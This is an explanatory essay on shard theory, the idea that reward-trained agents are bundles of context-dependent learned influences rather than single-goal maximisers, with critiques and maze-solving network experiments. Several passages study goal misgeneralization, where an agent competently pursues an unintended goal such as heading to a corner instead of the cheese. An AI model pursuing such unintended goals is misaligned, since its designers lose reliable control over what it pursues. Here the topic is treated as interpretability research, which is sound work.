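# Are AI agents well modeled as collections of contextually activated "shards"?

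## What the thesis says and which models it competes with

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how agents that learn from reward come to have goals. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as an animal, a person, or a program that plays video games. Economists and AI researchers usually describe an agent as having one fixed goal and choosing whatever actions serve it best. Shard theorists instead describe it as a bundle of many learned influences on decisions, most of which matter only in particular situations. For example, they would say that a child's desire for sweets is strong when a sweet is in view and almost absent during a maths lesson, and that this needn't be explained by a single underlying goal. It is still an open question which description better explains and predicts what a trained agent will do.

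Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set out the idea in a September 2022 essay on human values. Pope explained their practical interest in the subject on the AI-safety podcast AXRP in 2023. He argued that the best way to give AI systems human-like values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that gives people theirs, and that this process is essentially the same sort of learning that engineers use on neural networks. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside their group, condensed the scattered writings on the idea into nine theses. The first is "Agents are well modeled as being made of shards", and he described shards as contextually activated influences on decisions. Several of the other eight presuppose it, such as the claim that shards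 compete by bidding for plans.

### The baby and the juice

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and some outcomes trigger a reward signal. The signal strengthens the computations that ran just before it, so they run more readily in similar situations later. Each such occasion is a reinforcement event. Credit assignment is the rule that picks which computations to strengthen, and in a brain it may be crude. *Shard Theory* (David Udell, 2022) proposes a plausible rule that strengthens everything that ran during the last 30 seconds, except what was already running just before that.

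Pope and Turner assume that the human cortex starts out largely random, that the brain learns to predict its own sensory input, and that reward reinforces what the brain does. In their account, prediction gradually produces a world model, which includes things the brain isn't currently sensing. Building on this, they tell a story about a baby.

Suppose the genome wires up a circuit that gives reward when the tongue tastes sugar. A baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip from it, and the circuit fires. The reward strengthens the computations that moved her arm. After enough repetitions, she develops a reflex to grab juice when she sees it in front of her. Because the reflex depends on seeing the pouch, it doesn't activate when the juice is behind her.

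Later she develops a rudimentary world model that can represent juice she cannot see. One day she turns around, sees the pouch, and the old reflex leads her to grab it and drink. Reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it ties the turn to the belief that the juice is behind her, which her senses do not supply. Udell gives a similar example in which random crying brings a lollipop close enough to trigger an older reflex, and credit assignment then strengthens the crying too. Routines accumulate in this way. The same sugar reward produces them all, and they all push toward the same sort of outcome. Pope and Turner call the collection a juice-shard.

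Other rewards have built other shards, such as ones for playing with toys or interacting with adults. A baby who keeps switching between moving toward the juice and moving toward a friendly face will get little of either, so learning favours a planner that settles on one course of action. Pope and Turner describe this process as shards bidding for plans. "Bidding" is a metaphor for a learned influence. When the juice-shard is active, it fires in ways that have previously made plans ending in juice more likely to win. Chan pointed out that the theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard carries or how the planner combines them.

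The juice-shard steers toward juice, not necessarily toward the reward that built it. On AXRP, Pope compares reward to a chisel that carves the agent's values. He and Turner intend the account to cover much more than a desire for sugar. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of the essay, gives the example of a person whose reward centre responds to a friend's smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or telling a joke, and these thoughts then influence later decisions.

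A shard is a set of contextually activated computations that influence decisions and grew out of similar past reinforcement events. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as the rule "if juice is in front of me, grab it". A computation is contextually activated if it influences decisions strongly in some situations and weakly or not at all in others. "Context" here means every input that reaches the computation, including hunger, memories and beliefs. Pope's example on AXRP is a shard that becomes active when a person's own thoughts turn rude and nudges the next thought away from rudeness. The context can therefore differ even when an observer sees the same scene twice, which makes the theory more realistic about people but also harder to refute.

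Pope and Turner add that shards are not full subagents, meaning complete agents within the larger one. When a reader asked what this excluded, one of them guessed that even the most advanced shards lack private world models that they could consult separately from the rest of the mind. Udell allowed for more agent-like shards. He thought shards might share the circuits that recognise things or might each have their own, in which case a shard would have its own way of categorising the world. He also expected large shards to become clever enough to scheme against one another. Early proponents of shard theory therefore did not agree on how agent-like a shard can get.

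### Three other ways to describe a trained agent

Chan explained the thesis by comparing it with three alternatives. The most familiar is the rational agent model, which describes an agent as one fixed utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, plus a search for actions that score well on it. Many writers also assume that a trained agent's utility function is its reward. Chan's version of the shard view rejects both the single ranking of outcomes and the near-optimal search. For example, a baby made of shards can dither between an adult and a bottle in a way that looks irrational under any one set of preferences.

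Adults provide better examples. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, brought up people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. Pope replied that this is baffling in an agent with one fixed utility for biscuits and another for fitness. Such an agent would weigh the two and act on the result, so it would gain nothing by keeping biscuits out of reach. The behaviour makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an influence that is otherwise quiet, and the influences active during calm planning lead the person to avoid triggering it. A defender of the rational agent model can still account for the behaviour by adding a penalty for temptation to the utility function, but this makes the function more complicated.

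Not every departure from reward is evidence for shards. Researchers have trained agents that, in new situations, competently pursue a goal their designers did not intend, a failure they call goal misgeneralization. A game-playing agent that learned to run to the right, because the coin was always there in training, may have a stable goal, though the wrong one. Behaviour that no single goal fits across situations is evidence against the rational agent model.

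Shard theorists also disagree about how deep this conflict goes. Udell regarded shards as what a utility function looks like in a mind too small to hold one. On this view, each shard stands for a term in the function, and shards that negotiated perfectly would together act much like a single maximiser, so a sharded agent can approach the ideal of the rational agent. Pope told AXRP that he used to believe the shards would make every beneficial bargain. He had come to doubt it because the bargaining requires forecasting every context the agent will meet, and the computation probably grows exponentially. On his later view, real agents have no good reason to reach the rational ideal.

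Subagent models are more similar to the shard view. They describe an agent as several parts, each a fairly rational agent with its own goal. The shard view also divides the agent into parts but doesn't require them to be rational. The juice-shard, for example, might activate only at the sight of one type of bottle, and by default it carries out learned strategies without doing its own planning. Chan saw another difference in that subagent models often allow desires that evolution built in, while shards have to be learned.

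Kaj Sotala, who had written a long series of essays on the mind as a collection of subagents, objected in the comments that this did not describe his model. Like shards, his subagents could be inactive most of the time. Some pursued goals, while others only ran habitual strategies learned through reinforcement. They too made competing bids, and a mechanism chose among them based partly on their track records. Chan agreed that the two views had a lot in common. He had taken his idea of subagents from more formal work in AI safety and would class Sotala's model as closer to shard theory, though he found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase for something without much of a goal. Sotala had himself gradually moved toward the terms "subsystems" and "parts". Evidence that an agent consists of many parts, each active only in certain situations, therefore counts against one fixed goal, and perhaps against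 strictly rational subagents, but it doesn't distinguish shard theory from a model like Sotala's.

The third comparison was with Steven Byrnes's model of the brain, which separates what is learned from what is inherited. Part 3 of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, to a Learning Subsystem, whose output is useless at first and improves within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem whose workings the genome specifies. It runs some reactions directly and sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

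Chan wrote that shard theory and Byrnes's model differ in how much they treat as innate. In shard theory, the genome fixes only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli, so a baby has to learn any tendency to listen to authority. The steering part of Byrnes's model, as Chan read it, also contained social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe. Byrnes replied that this was confused, because he more or less accepts the same restriction. He considers the bodily reaction of disgust innate, but thinks people learn the concept of disgust and the range of thoughts and situations that set off the reaction, although some tastes and smells can trigger it directly. Chan added a link to the correction.

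This misreading is easy to make because Byrnes lists social instincts, and the drives behind disgust and awe, among the contents of the Steering Subsystem. But by "drive" he means an ingredient of the reward function. An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, emerges only when drives interact with learned content. On AXRP, Pope cited Byrnes's essays as support for his own picture of the brain. The two may still disagree about how rich the innate rewards are, but the shard thesis depends little on that. Byrnes's model is better read as an account of where reinforcement comes from than as a competitor.

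### Context and origin

Contextual activation and origin in reinforcement are separate properties, and a computation can have one without the other. Byrnes mentions a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects birds and is wired directly to a circuit for running away. It is highly contextual, but it isn't a shard, because it is innate. Reward might also build a single process that pursues one goal in every situation, and so isn't contextually activated. Chan predicts something similar in the fifth thesis, where shards that act strategically in all contexts gradually take control. If that happened, the first thesis would describe young agents better than mature ones.

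The condition that shards originate in reinforcement is looser than it sounds. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), which treats the statement about shards as more of a definition than a claim, stresses that the computations were useful for steering toward reward in the past and may no longer be. If a designer replaces the reward with one that never gives any reward, some learning algorithms stop changing the agent, so it behaves as before. Reinforcement can also strengthen computations by mistake. In actor-critic learning, a common method, one component estimates how promising each situation is, and the algorithm strengthens actions that lead to promising ones. A wrong estimate can entrench an action that never brought any reward.

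Finding that different influences control a network's behavior in different situations is evidence of contextual activation. To show that the influences are shards, a researcher must also trace them to the network's history of reinforcement. This is hardest for language models, which acquire most of their abilities by predicting text, before they receive any reward. Udell's terminology would remove the difficulty by definition, because he treats supervised learning, in which a network trains on a fixed set of examples, as reinforcement learning where the learner's outputs do not affect what it sees next. Nearly every trained network would then meet the requirement about origin, so that requirement would rule out very little.

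### What "well modeled" asks for

As Chan words the thesis, a description of an agent as made of shards should be reasonably compact and should predict behaviour in cases nobody has yet examined. The agent need not contain distinct objects that match the word "shard". A description is not useful merely because it is possible. Pope made this point against utility functions, since one can define a function that even a rock maximises. He added that researchers can sometimes rewrite a neural network as a procedure that minimises a so-called energy function, with exactly the same outputs, and that this function reveals no more about the network's preferences than its raw weights do. The same objection applies to shards, since Chan remarked that one can almost always divide an agent's behaviour into fragments, even if the agent is perfectly rational.

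The thesis therefore needs to make predictions that a one-goal description doesn't make, or makes only by becoming much more complicated. Turner later listed several while discussing his group's study of a maze-solving network. He predicted that a trained agent will have multiple goals that activate in different contexts, that its past reinforcement events will show which goal is active in which context, and that each goal will consist of subshards that a researcher can manipulate separately.

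Testing that last prediction requires looking inside a policy network, a neural network that maps what an agent observes to probabilities of actions. Each unit in the network produces a number for a given input, called its activation. An intervention changes activations while the network runs to see what effects they have. If subshards are real working parts, changing the right activations should weaken the agent's tendency to pursue one goal and leave its other tendencies largely intact. However, Chan noted in December 2022 that no procedure existed for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent.

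## Conceptual arguments for and against the shard model

In their 2022 essay, Pope and Turner argued mostly from familiar facts about people. For example, most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but few give the same sum to save a child in another country. The philosopher Peter Singer had used this contrast to argue that people should give more, and Pope and Turner used it to illustrate contextual activation. They suggested that most of the rewards that teach people to care about children come from meeting children face to face, for example when a child smiles back. The resulting shard should therefore activate strongly when a person sees a child and only weakly when they read about one in an appeal letter. They explained why people avoid the sweets aisle in much the same way as Pope later explained the banished Oreos.

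A theory that could explain any behaviour would explain nothing, so shard theory's proponents also gave an example of something it rules out. The example is a made-up claim that being surrounded by tall sunflowers makes people timid and easier to sell things to. Hardly anyone has been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers, so people shouldn't have a shard that produces this behaviour. This is a weak test, because nobody believed the claim and most other theories of the mind would reject it too.

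Pope and Turner admitted that one animal result seemed to count against their theory. Pigeons, like people, show a sunk-cost effect, persisting with a course of action because of what they have already put into it. If people learn this bias from experiences that only humans have, pigeons shouldn't show it. But pigeons also learn from reward, so the result counts against the theory only if the bias is innate.

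Nobody has a record of the rewards a person received while growing up, so a theorist explaining known behaviour can choose a history that fits. If people gave more to distant strangers than to nearby ones, a shard theorist could point to the praise that charity attracts. Predictions made in advance would prevent this. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, one proponent answered that the theory was easiest to refute through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. He conceded that the theory doesn't exclude many values or actions, since some history of reinforcement could produce almost any of them. Artificial agents are better test subjects because researchers can record every reward. Udell's *Shard Theory* described the programme's aim as explaining the systematic relationships between an agent's reinforcement schedule and its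 learned values, and researchers can check those relationships directly in artificial agents.

The human evidence also has problems. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives them from experience. One reply in defense of shard theory was that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, though nobody thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes could affect how well certain brain regions learn without specifying what they learn. *shard theory is it true for humans*, which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, found that its emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a particular cue. It also found that shard theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. If they do, one experience could change what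 a person cares about in many situations at once, and human values would depend less on context than the juice story suggests.

### Chan's appraisal

Chan strongly agreed that researchers should model the internal dynamics of agents in more detail than the rational agent model does, but he was not convinced that shards were the right level of analysis. This was partly because he disagreed with the later theses, and partly because he was confused about what a shard is and how he would identify one in a neural network, or even in himself. He asked shard theorists for a working definition or a formalism, even a toy one, and for experiments on small networks.

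When a reader pressed him on the remark about himself, he explained that he could break his own habits into fragments, as one can with almost any agent's behaviour. But shard theory also holds that the fragments care about different things, with one shard for juice and another for candy. He called these shards of value, as opposed to shards of cognition, and said they didn't match his experience. The distinction also matters for experiments, because finding a contextually activated circuit in a maze-solving network, such as one that detects walls, would not show that the network has several goals.

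For the experiments, Chan suggested small game-playing agents such as the one that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers could locate the circuit that makes it run right, then look for the same circuit in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They could also retrain the agent to seek the coin and watch the new behaviour develop. Connecting part of the network to the rewards that shaped it would test the origin of shards as well as their structure.

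*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes a definition precise enough to turn into code. Each reward-driven update raises some of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and lowers others. The proposal is to collect many such updates and train a sparse autoencoder on them, which is a network that learns to rebuild each update from a few entries in a learned dictionary. The shards would be the dictionary entries, each a pattern of parameter changes that recurs across many updates. Two reinforcement events would count as similar if their updates used the same entry.

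In practice, storing the updates takes a great deal of memory, the autoencoder would be enormous, and a few entries might not be enough to rebuild an update. On this last point, the proposal cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a language model's parameters. It ends with an invitation for somebody to try the method. Success would give Chan the procedure he wanted for finding candidate shards, but someone would still have to work out what each recurring pattern of updates does, since it could just as easily improve the agent's vision as give it a goal.

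### Is it more than a bag of heuristics?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, complained in March 2024 that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought its literal content restated many machine-learning researchers' default attitude toward neural networks, which is to "assume they're just a set of heuristics". He wanted an account of how simple heuristics combine into larger units that become more goal-directed at each level, an idea he traced to Marvin Minsky's book *Society of Mind*. For example, ordinary concern for other people might grow into a utilitarian part of the mind that systematically pursues everyone's welfare. Pope and Turner had estimated that most shards were optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Ngo thought they were so keen to rebut the picture of agents as rational maximizers that they ignored the most interesting question,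 which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

Turner replied that he wasn't ignoring it, and that he had once written about it in some detail but burned out before getting past introductory material. He also rejected the comparison with heuristics. He thought people who make it imagine an ensemble of shallow statistical functions, whereas he meant heuristics that interlock and call on one another until intelligence gradually builds up. This difference is real and suggests something to look for inside a network, but Turner gave no measure of how much interlocking is required, so sceptics and shard theorists could each interpret nearly any result in their own terms. By then he had turned to experiments, partly because he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real systems develop several situational shards. He believed his group's maze study later confirmed it.

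Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, was more favourable. In the same thread he called shard theory an improvement on both the heuristics picture and the rational maximiser, but he also quoted an earlier comment in which he had criticised it. He wrote that the theory starts with reflexes such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with competing shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another, but doesn't explain the steps in between. He added that modelling the shards as rational agents recreates the original puzzle within each shard.

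Turner had answered the earlier comment by saying that the hole was smaller than Kokotajlo claimed, "but still substantial". He pointed to the essay's account of how planning begins. Once a baby can predict what her movements will do, reward can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it". This rule uses a prediction, so it is more than a reflex, but it is much simpler than negotiation. Turner doubted that mature shards were exactly rational agents but said he was confused about the ways in which they are agentic.

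Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, compared the account with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo includes a value network, which estimates how promising a position is. Shard theory seemed to him to replace this network with a collection of shards. But he already expected a value network to respond very differently in different positions, so he couldn't see which predictions changed. He asked whether sharding was a way to describe any network in human terms or a claim about what kind of network it is. If it is the latter, its defenders need to say which networks would not be shard-like.

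*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) suggests that transformers, the networks behind language models, might form separate shard-like circuits more readily than the deep convolutional networks that process images. Transformers have many more parameters and add together the outputs of their successive layers, while convolutional networks combine features in a more multiplicative hierarchy. If these differences encourage shards, some networks should be more sharded than others, and researchers could compare them. In December 2022, however, there were almost no studies of the inner workings of large policy-gradient networks, which reinforcement learning trains by adjusting the probabilities of their actions.

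In a review of the original essay, alignment researcher Jan Kulveit judged most of its claims true or approximately true, but almost none of the true ones new. In his view, earlier work on predictive processing (which treats the brain as a system for predicting its inputs) and on multi-agent models of mind had already covered them. He found the new claims mostly confused, including the claim that the genome cannot directly specify human values. He also objected that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

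The thesis can be true without being new, and its resemblance to earlier ideas may even support it. One reader noticed that "bidding" closely resembles Stephan Guyenet's description of the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish. Different regions each specialise in one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey. They send bids of varying strength to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, which lets the strongest through. The resemblance makes competition between situational influences more plausible as a design for a brain, but it isn't evidence that reward created those influences, since the lamprey could have inherited them.

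### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why shard theorists need to look inside agents. A baby can go for the juice or approach an adult. The juice influence has strength 3 when the juice is visible and 0.5 when it isn't, and the "approach adult" influence always has strength 2. A standard formula called softmax turns strengths into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each strength and divides the result by the total:

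- Juice visible: e^3 / (e^3 + e^2) = 20.1 / 27.5, or about 73% for juice.
- Juice not visible: e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^2) = 1.65 / 9.04, or about 18% for juice.

A single utility function can also describe this desire for juice, which seems to come and go with the context. Let v equal 1 when the juice is visible and 0 when it isn't, and give juice a utility of 0.5 + 2.5v and the adult a utility of 2. An agent that tends to choose the option with higher utility, with softmax describing its mistakes, picks juice 73% of the time when it is visible and 18% when it isn't. The same method works for any agent that gives every action a nonzero probability. Set the utility of each action in each context to the logarithm of its probability there, and softmax reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. Observed choices alone therefore can't rule out a single utility function if that function may depend on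 the whole context.

Even if we require the utility function to score only outcomes, so that juice is worth the same wherever it is, the baby might be acting sensibly. If juice is worth 3 and she thinks she has a one-in-six chance of finding it when it is out of sight, its expected value is 0.5, which gives the same choice rates as before. An experiment could help test this. If she learns that hidden juice is just as easy to get, and her desire for juice is fixed, she should go back to choosing it 73% of the time. If she still chooses it only about 18% of the time, her desire seems to depend on seeing the juice. A defender of the single utility function could still add visibility as a term, like the penalty for temptation in the Oreo case.

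Interventions provide a further test. The shard model predicts that if a researcher set the juice influence to zero and left everything else alone, the baby would choose juice about 12% of the time whether or not she could see it, and her interest in adults relative to toys would not change. In a network that scores every option with the same machinery, it may be impossible to weaken the pull of juice without also changing the pull of the other options.

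Evidence for the thesis therefore has to answer four questions:

1. Does the goal that the agent pursues change with context, even when its chances of success stay the same?
2. Do distinct internal parts serve distinct goals?
3. Does changing one part alter only the pursuit of its own goal?
4. Does the shard model predict new cases better than a single utility function of similar complexity?

An agent could have separate parts and still be easier to predict from a single goal, if the parts nearly always work toward the same end. So the fourth question is the closest to what Chan's phrase "well modeled" requires.

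### Would the thesis survive a takeover?

Chan's fifth thesis is that agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will end up in control. A "be healthy" shard might steer a person away from the sweet shop, so the desire for sweets never activates and reward never strengthens it again. In the example above, suppose "approach adult" is the strategic influence and training raises its strength from 2 to 6. The baby now goes for juice about 5% of the time when she sees it and 0.4% when she doesn't. Context still affects her internally, but an observer would see a baby with one goal. Chan expected agents to become more coherent over time if shard theory was right, though he didn't know whether shards would seize power or merge.

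He also expected coherence for a reason that doesn't depend on shards. Training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. As the range of tasks grows, fewer proxies for reward work in all of them, so training should favour agents that pursue reward directly. Turner objected that such arguments ignore how training produces agents. He pointed out that wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring, but no series of mutations leads to them. Similarly, reinforcement can only strengthen what an agent actually does. If a game contains a glitch worth a million points that takes 300 exact moves to reach, an agent may never stumble on it and so never learn to want it. His objection shows that coherence isn't guaranteed, but not that it's unlikely, especially when the intermediate steps also bring reward.

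If a takeover does happen, one answer is that the shard thesis stops holding and the rational agent model fits the mature agent better. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, asked Turner why shards would not eventually settle on an explicit utility function that represents all their values, which would guarantee that they never interfered with one another. Turner agreed that a wide range of shard-based minds would settle into something like this, but considered it a mild claim. He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds and keeps daydreaming about dogs at work. It would get more of both if it stopped, so its shards have a reason to coordinate. They would also reject a utility function if they foresaw and disliked its results, such as a universe tiled with tiny dog-like and diamond-like shapes.

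Turner's reply supports the other answer, that the thesis still holds because the shards determine which utility function the agent adopts. One of Chan's readers went further and argued that a coherent agent is still made of shards, because both its planning and evaluation run on them. Pope doubted on AXRP that shards can make every beneficial bargain, which is another reason to expect individual shards to remain visible, at least in agents with limited computing power.

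How an agent acquired its utility function can matter a great deal for designing its training but very little for predicting what the finished agent will do. If every part of an agent pushes toward the same goal in every situation, calling it sharded would make the shard thesis impossible to refute. The thesis is therefore best read as a claim about agents that are not yet that coherent. How many of today's agents fit that description is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to measure for language models.

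## Experiments on small reinforcement-learning networks

Within weeks of Chan's call for experiments, Turner's group was studying an agent from the same family as the coin-seeking one Chan had suggested. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and gives probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. Another group had trained it on 100,000 computer-generated mazes that always had the cheese in the 5×5 region at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned the only reward and ended the game. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

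### What predicts the mouse's choice

Before publishing, the team invited readers to guess the results. One outside commenter expected the mouse to generally go right but to turn aside for cheese within about five squares. This was roughly right, although the commenter had already talked with the team about its findings. The same commenter gave only a 40% chance that the agent had several contextually activated goals, and 50% that it had something weirder. So someone could anticipate the behaviour without accepting the shard model.

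To measure the pattern, the team ran the mouse through more than 5,000 mazes that contain a decision square, the point where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that uses three distances is right 82.4% of the time. The mouse is more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese is near the corner, when it is few steps from the decision square, and when it is close to the decision square in a straight line. Mini and colleagues also dropped each distance in turn:

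| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The straight-line distance matters most for the theory. An agent that values the cheese and the corner by fixed amounts, and prefers to get things sooner, should care how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks through a wall. Turner had used shard theory to propose testing for an effect of straight-line distance before the project began, so this is one of the theory's few advance predictions. But the evidence for it is weak. Dropping the straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it made no difference. The team also fitted the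 model to 13 networks from the same family, each trained with a different cheese region. The effect had the predicted direction in nine, vanished in three and reversed in one.

The distance from the cheese to the corner has a much stronger influence. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, while in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theorists would expect this, since all the mouse's rewards came near the corner and cheese should influence it most in situations similar to those where it was rewarded.

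However, the team later described a simple utility function that might fit as well. Under this function, the mouse gains a little value on each turn from being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. It would avoid cheese far from the corner because fetching it means spending turns in a worse place. The team doubted that such a function would fit the data and suspected that a shard description would be more compact, but it had not compared the two. It is therefore unclear whether the shard model predicts new cases better than a single utility function of similar complexity.

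The networks in the family also provide some evidence that where reward occurred during training affected what the agent learned to pursue. Two networks trained with the cheese always in the corner square or the 2×2 region around it did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, but networks trained with larger regions did.

Turner also concluded that the 5×5 network can't just have learned one of several goals that fit its rewards equally well. Going to the corner would not have earned the most reward in training, because the cheese was usually somewhere else in the region. He thought this refuted very confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects goals that maximise reward, though a reader doubted that anyone held the view as he described it.

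### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that works as a rough map of the maze. The team moved the cheese around and found 11 channels in which high activations follow it. They then tested what these channels contribute by resampling, which meant running the network on a second maze and copying the 11 channels' activations into a run on the first. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should affect the network's output only when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes.

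Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at a decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The changes with matching locations suggest that the channels also carry other information. The contrast was smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, where the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with random cheese locations and by 0.88% with matching ones. This average includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice, so it may hide larger effects at the forks.

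The team could also steer the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for targets near the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

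In another intervention, the team recorded the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations for the rest of the run made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse toward the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

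These interventions come close to changing one goal without affecting the others, which the shard model predicts is possible. The mouse still found its way through the maze after the team subtracted the cheese vector, whereas random changes of similar size made its behaviour somewhat incoherent. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) also reported in an earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, that switching off channel 55 slightly weakened cheese-seeking and had no other visible effect. They suggested they had found a subshard.

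### Belief or motive?

A reader of the blog post objected that channel 55 might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, in which case editing it would change that belief but not the agent's motive. Similarly, a hungry person who is convinced that the bread is in the other cupboard will walk there without becoming any more or less hungry.

Several of the team's results support the belief reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The belief reading also explains why adding the vector did nothing, since a mouse that already sees the cheese gains little from a stronger signal that it is there. An agent with one fixed goal would respond to a false belief in the same way, so the steering results don't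 favour shards over the rational agent model.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was his shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally where the cheese is. By this definition, a channel that supplies the location is part of the motivation. He added that any motive must eventually reduce to parts that don't look like motives, and that people will find this odd the first few times they see it. The reader accepted the general point but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in learning how motivations are structured.

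The team also suggested that different cheese channels start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55. If this is right, the channels feed several conditional rules, much like the subshards in the juice story. But the team said it didn't yet understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

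Turner nevertheless concluded that the group had looked for shards and "(I think) found them". The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the network contains separate parts for locating cheese and that its tendency to pursue cheese varies with the situation. To show a separate motive, a researcher would have to change how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese without changing where it locates the cheese. The team also acknowledged that "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" don't fully describe the agent's goals. When the mouse did neither in a maze, the team had at first dismissed that maze as an exception.

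*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a later study of the same network, found channels closer to the output, in the last convolutional layer, that push the mouse in particular directions. Channel 121, for example, pushes it up. In mazes like those from training, a high value in this channel almost always means that the cheese lies upward. When the cheese is elsewhere, a high value often points to the corner instead, and the mouse usually still goes up.

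To test whether the channel causes this, the study switched off channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. The same channel can therefore serve either destination, so any separation between the two goals has at least partly disappeared by this stage. The study suggested that many components each push for a move and that the last layers add up the pushes. This resembles bidding, but the components bid for moves, whereas Chan had asked for evidence of parts that care about different things.

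One explanation for the mixture, which the study called a wild guess, is that the mouse may have first learned to go to the corner and only later to go to the cheese, with training ending before the older habit had disappeared. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) provide broader evidence that early goals can persist. They trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Early goals could also influence those learned later, and conspicuous features of the environment shaped how behaviour carried over. This supports the claim that an agent's history of reinforcement matters, but a goal can persist without being active only in certain contexts.

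### How far the influence of cheese reaches

In 2024 another researcher tested contextual activation in the maze network by removing all the walls and comparing the mouse's preferred direction at every square with and without cheese. Cheese strongly changed the preferred direction at nearby squares but barely changed it at distant ones. The result also complicated the idea of a corner goal. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only near the other edges and corners, and its direction looked arbitrary in the middle of the maze.

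The researcher then trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a fact from a network's activations, to detect whether there was cheese in the maze. The researcher predicted that probes on early layers would succeed and that probes on later layers would fail when the mouse was far from the cheese, because the network would have dropped the unused information by then. But probes detected the cheese almost perfectly in most layers, and accuracy was still about 90% at the final layer, which chooses the action.

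The failed prediction is weaker evidence against the thesis than it may seem, because the network can keep information about the cheese all the time and still act on it only in some situations. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. When the researcher measured how much the cheese changed the activations, the effect in the later layers was much stronger when the mouse was near the cheese, and it mostly disappeared about four diagonal squares away.

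But the experiment can't show that the value of cheese itself depends on context. An agent that heavily discounts delayed rewards would also ignore distant cheese. In a maze without walls, straight-line distance and the number of steps are closely correlated, so the test can't distinguish a response to visible closeness from discounting. The empty mazes were also very different from the mazes used in training.

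### Several targets, one set of channels

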